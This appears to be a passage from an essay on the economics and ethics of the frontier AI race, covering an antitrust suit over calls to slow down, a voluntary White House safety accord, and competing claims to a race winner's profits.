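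Even public statements can lead to a lawsuit. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies, claiming that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). As of 3 October, no court had let them sue on behalf of other subscribers (Levine, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, 2026).

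In Gan's model, if developers all adopt the same slower pace, they shift computing power from research to serving customers. Customers then get more service from existing AI models but wait longer for better ones. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers gain overall.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Such a waiver would not cover profit sharing. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work didn't have to wait for a waiver. The subscribers say they don't object to companies asking for an exemption, so their complaint is about private agreements made without one.

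On 29 September, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord calls for each company to have internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

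None of these commitments concerns dividing profits. The accord's text, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". Amodei called the accord only "a start". It is voluntary and, as Gan notes, sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each developer still gains as much as before by getting ahead.

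### Who has a claim to the money

Rent dissipation is a reason to shrink the prize or narrow the gap between first and second place, but it doesn't show that the runner-up deserves whatever the winner gives up.

A developer that lost by three weeks can fairly say that it did almost the same work as the winner and had worse luck. But if luck decided the race, neither company deserves the difference in their gains, and that money could just as well go to the public. Nozick's argument for independent inventors doesn't justify giving the loser a share, because the loser is already free to sell its own model.

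The loser has a much better claim to a share of the gains if the developers agreed to share them before the race, because each developer accepted the risk of having to pay the others in return for its own share. Such an agreement gives nothing to a near-rival that refused to sign, and it cannot settle what the developers owe to people outside it.

The public bears the risk of a disaster without being party to the race. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner and there is a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost the public 1,000. The public's expected loss is 50. Nobody could compensate the public after a large enough disaster, so the winner would have to pay when the race ended well. A payment of about 53 would then cover the loss on average. The near-rivals have a poor claim to that part of the prize, since their own haste added to the danger. Even full payment would not mean that the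 public had agreed to take the risk.

People whose work went into the models can also claim a share of the gains. According to RadicalxChange, Anthropic's leaders discussed an internal memo in 2021 proposing that people whose data trains a model should own part of it in proportion to their contribution. Pricing each document would be too expensive, so a recent paper by Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez suggests rough shares for different kinds of contributors, based on the mix of training data and the measured effect of data on performance. This claim doesn't depend on who wins the race, so a developer that finishes third also owes its contributors something if it makes money from their work.

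RadicalxChange also argues that society bears AI's risks without sharing enough of its benefits. It prefers a collective fund to giving people shares they can sell. When Russia gave citizens shares in state companies in the 1990s, well-connected people soon bought them cheaply. But a national fund would leave out most of the people who bear the risk or supplied the data, because they live in other countries.

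The winner has a stronger claim to its profit than it may seem afterwards. Suppose five equally good developers each spend $20 billion and only one will earn anything. The prize has to be worth at least $100 billion for all five to break even on average. The winner would make a profit of $80 billion, but a smaller prize would not have attracted all five. Taking the money later, without warning, would break the terms on which investors paid for the research and make them warier next time. The case for a large reward is stronger still if AI is worth far more to users than developers can charge.

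However, society may not have needed all five developers. If two would have done nearly as well, a $40 billion prize announced in advance would have been enough to attract them. And if the winner finished first by skipping precautions, it earned part of its reward by endangering everyone else, and the need to pay for research doesn't justify that part.
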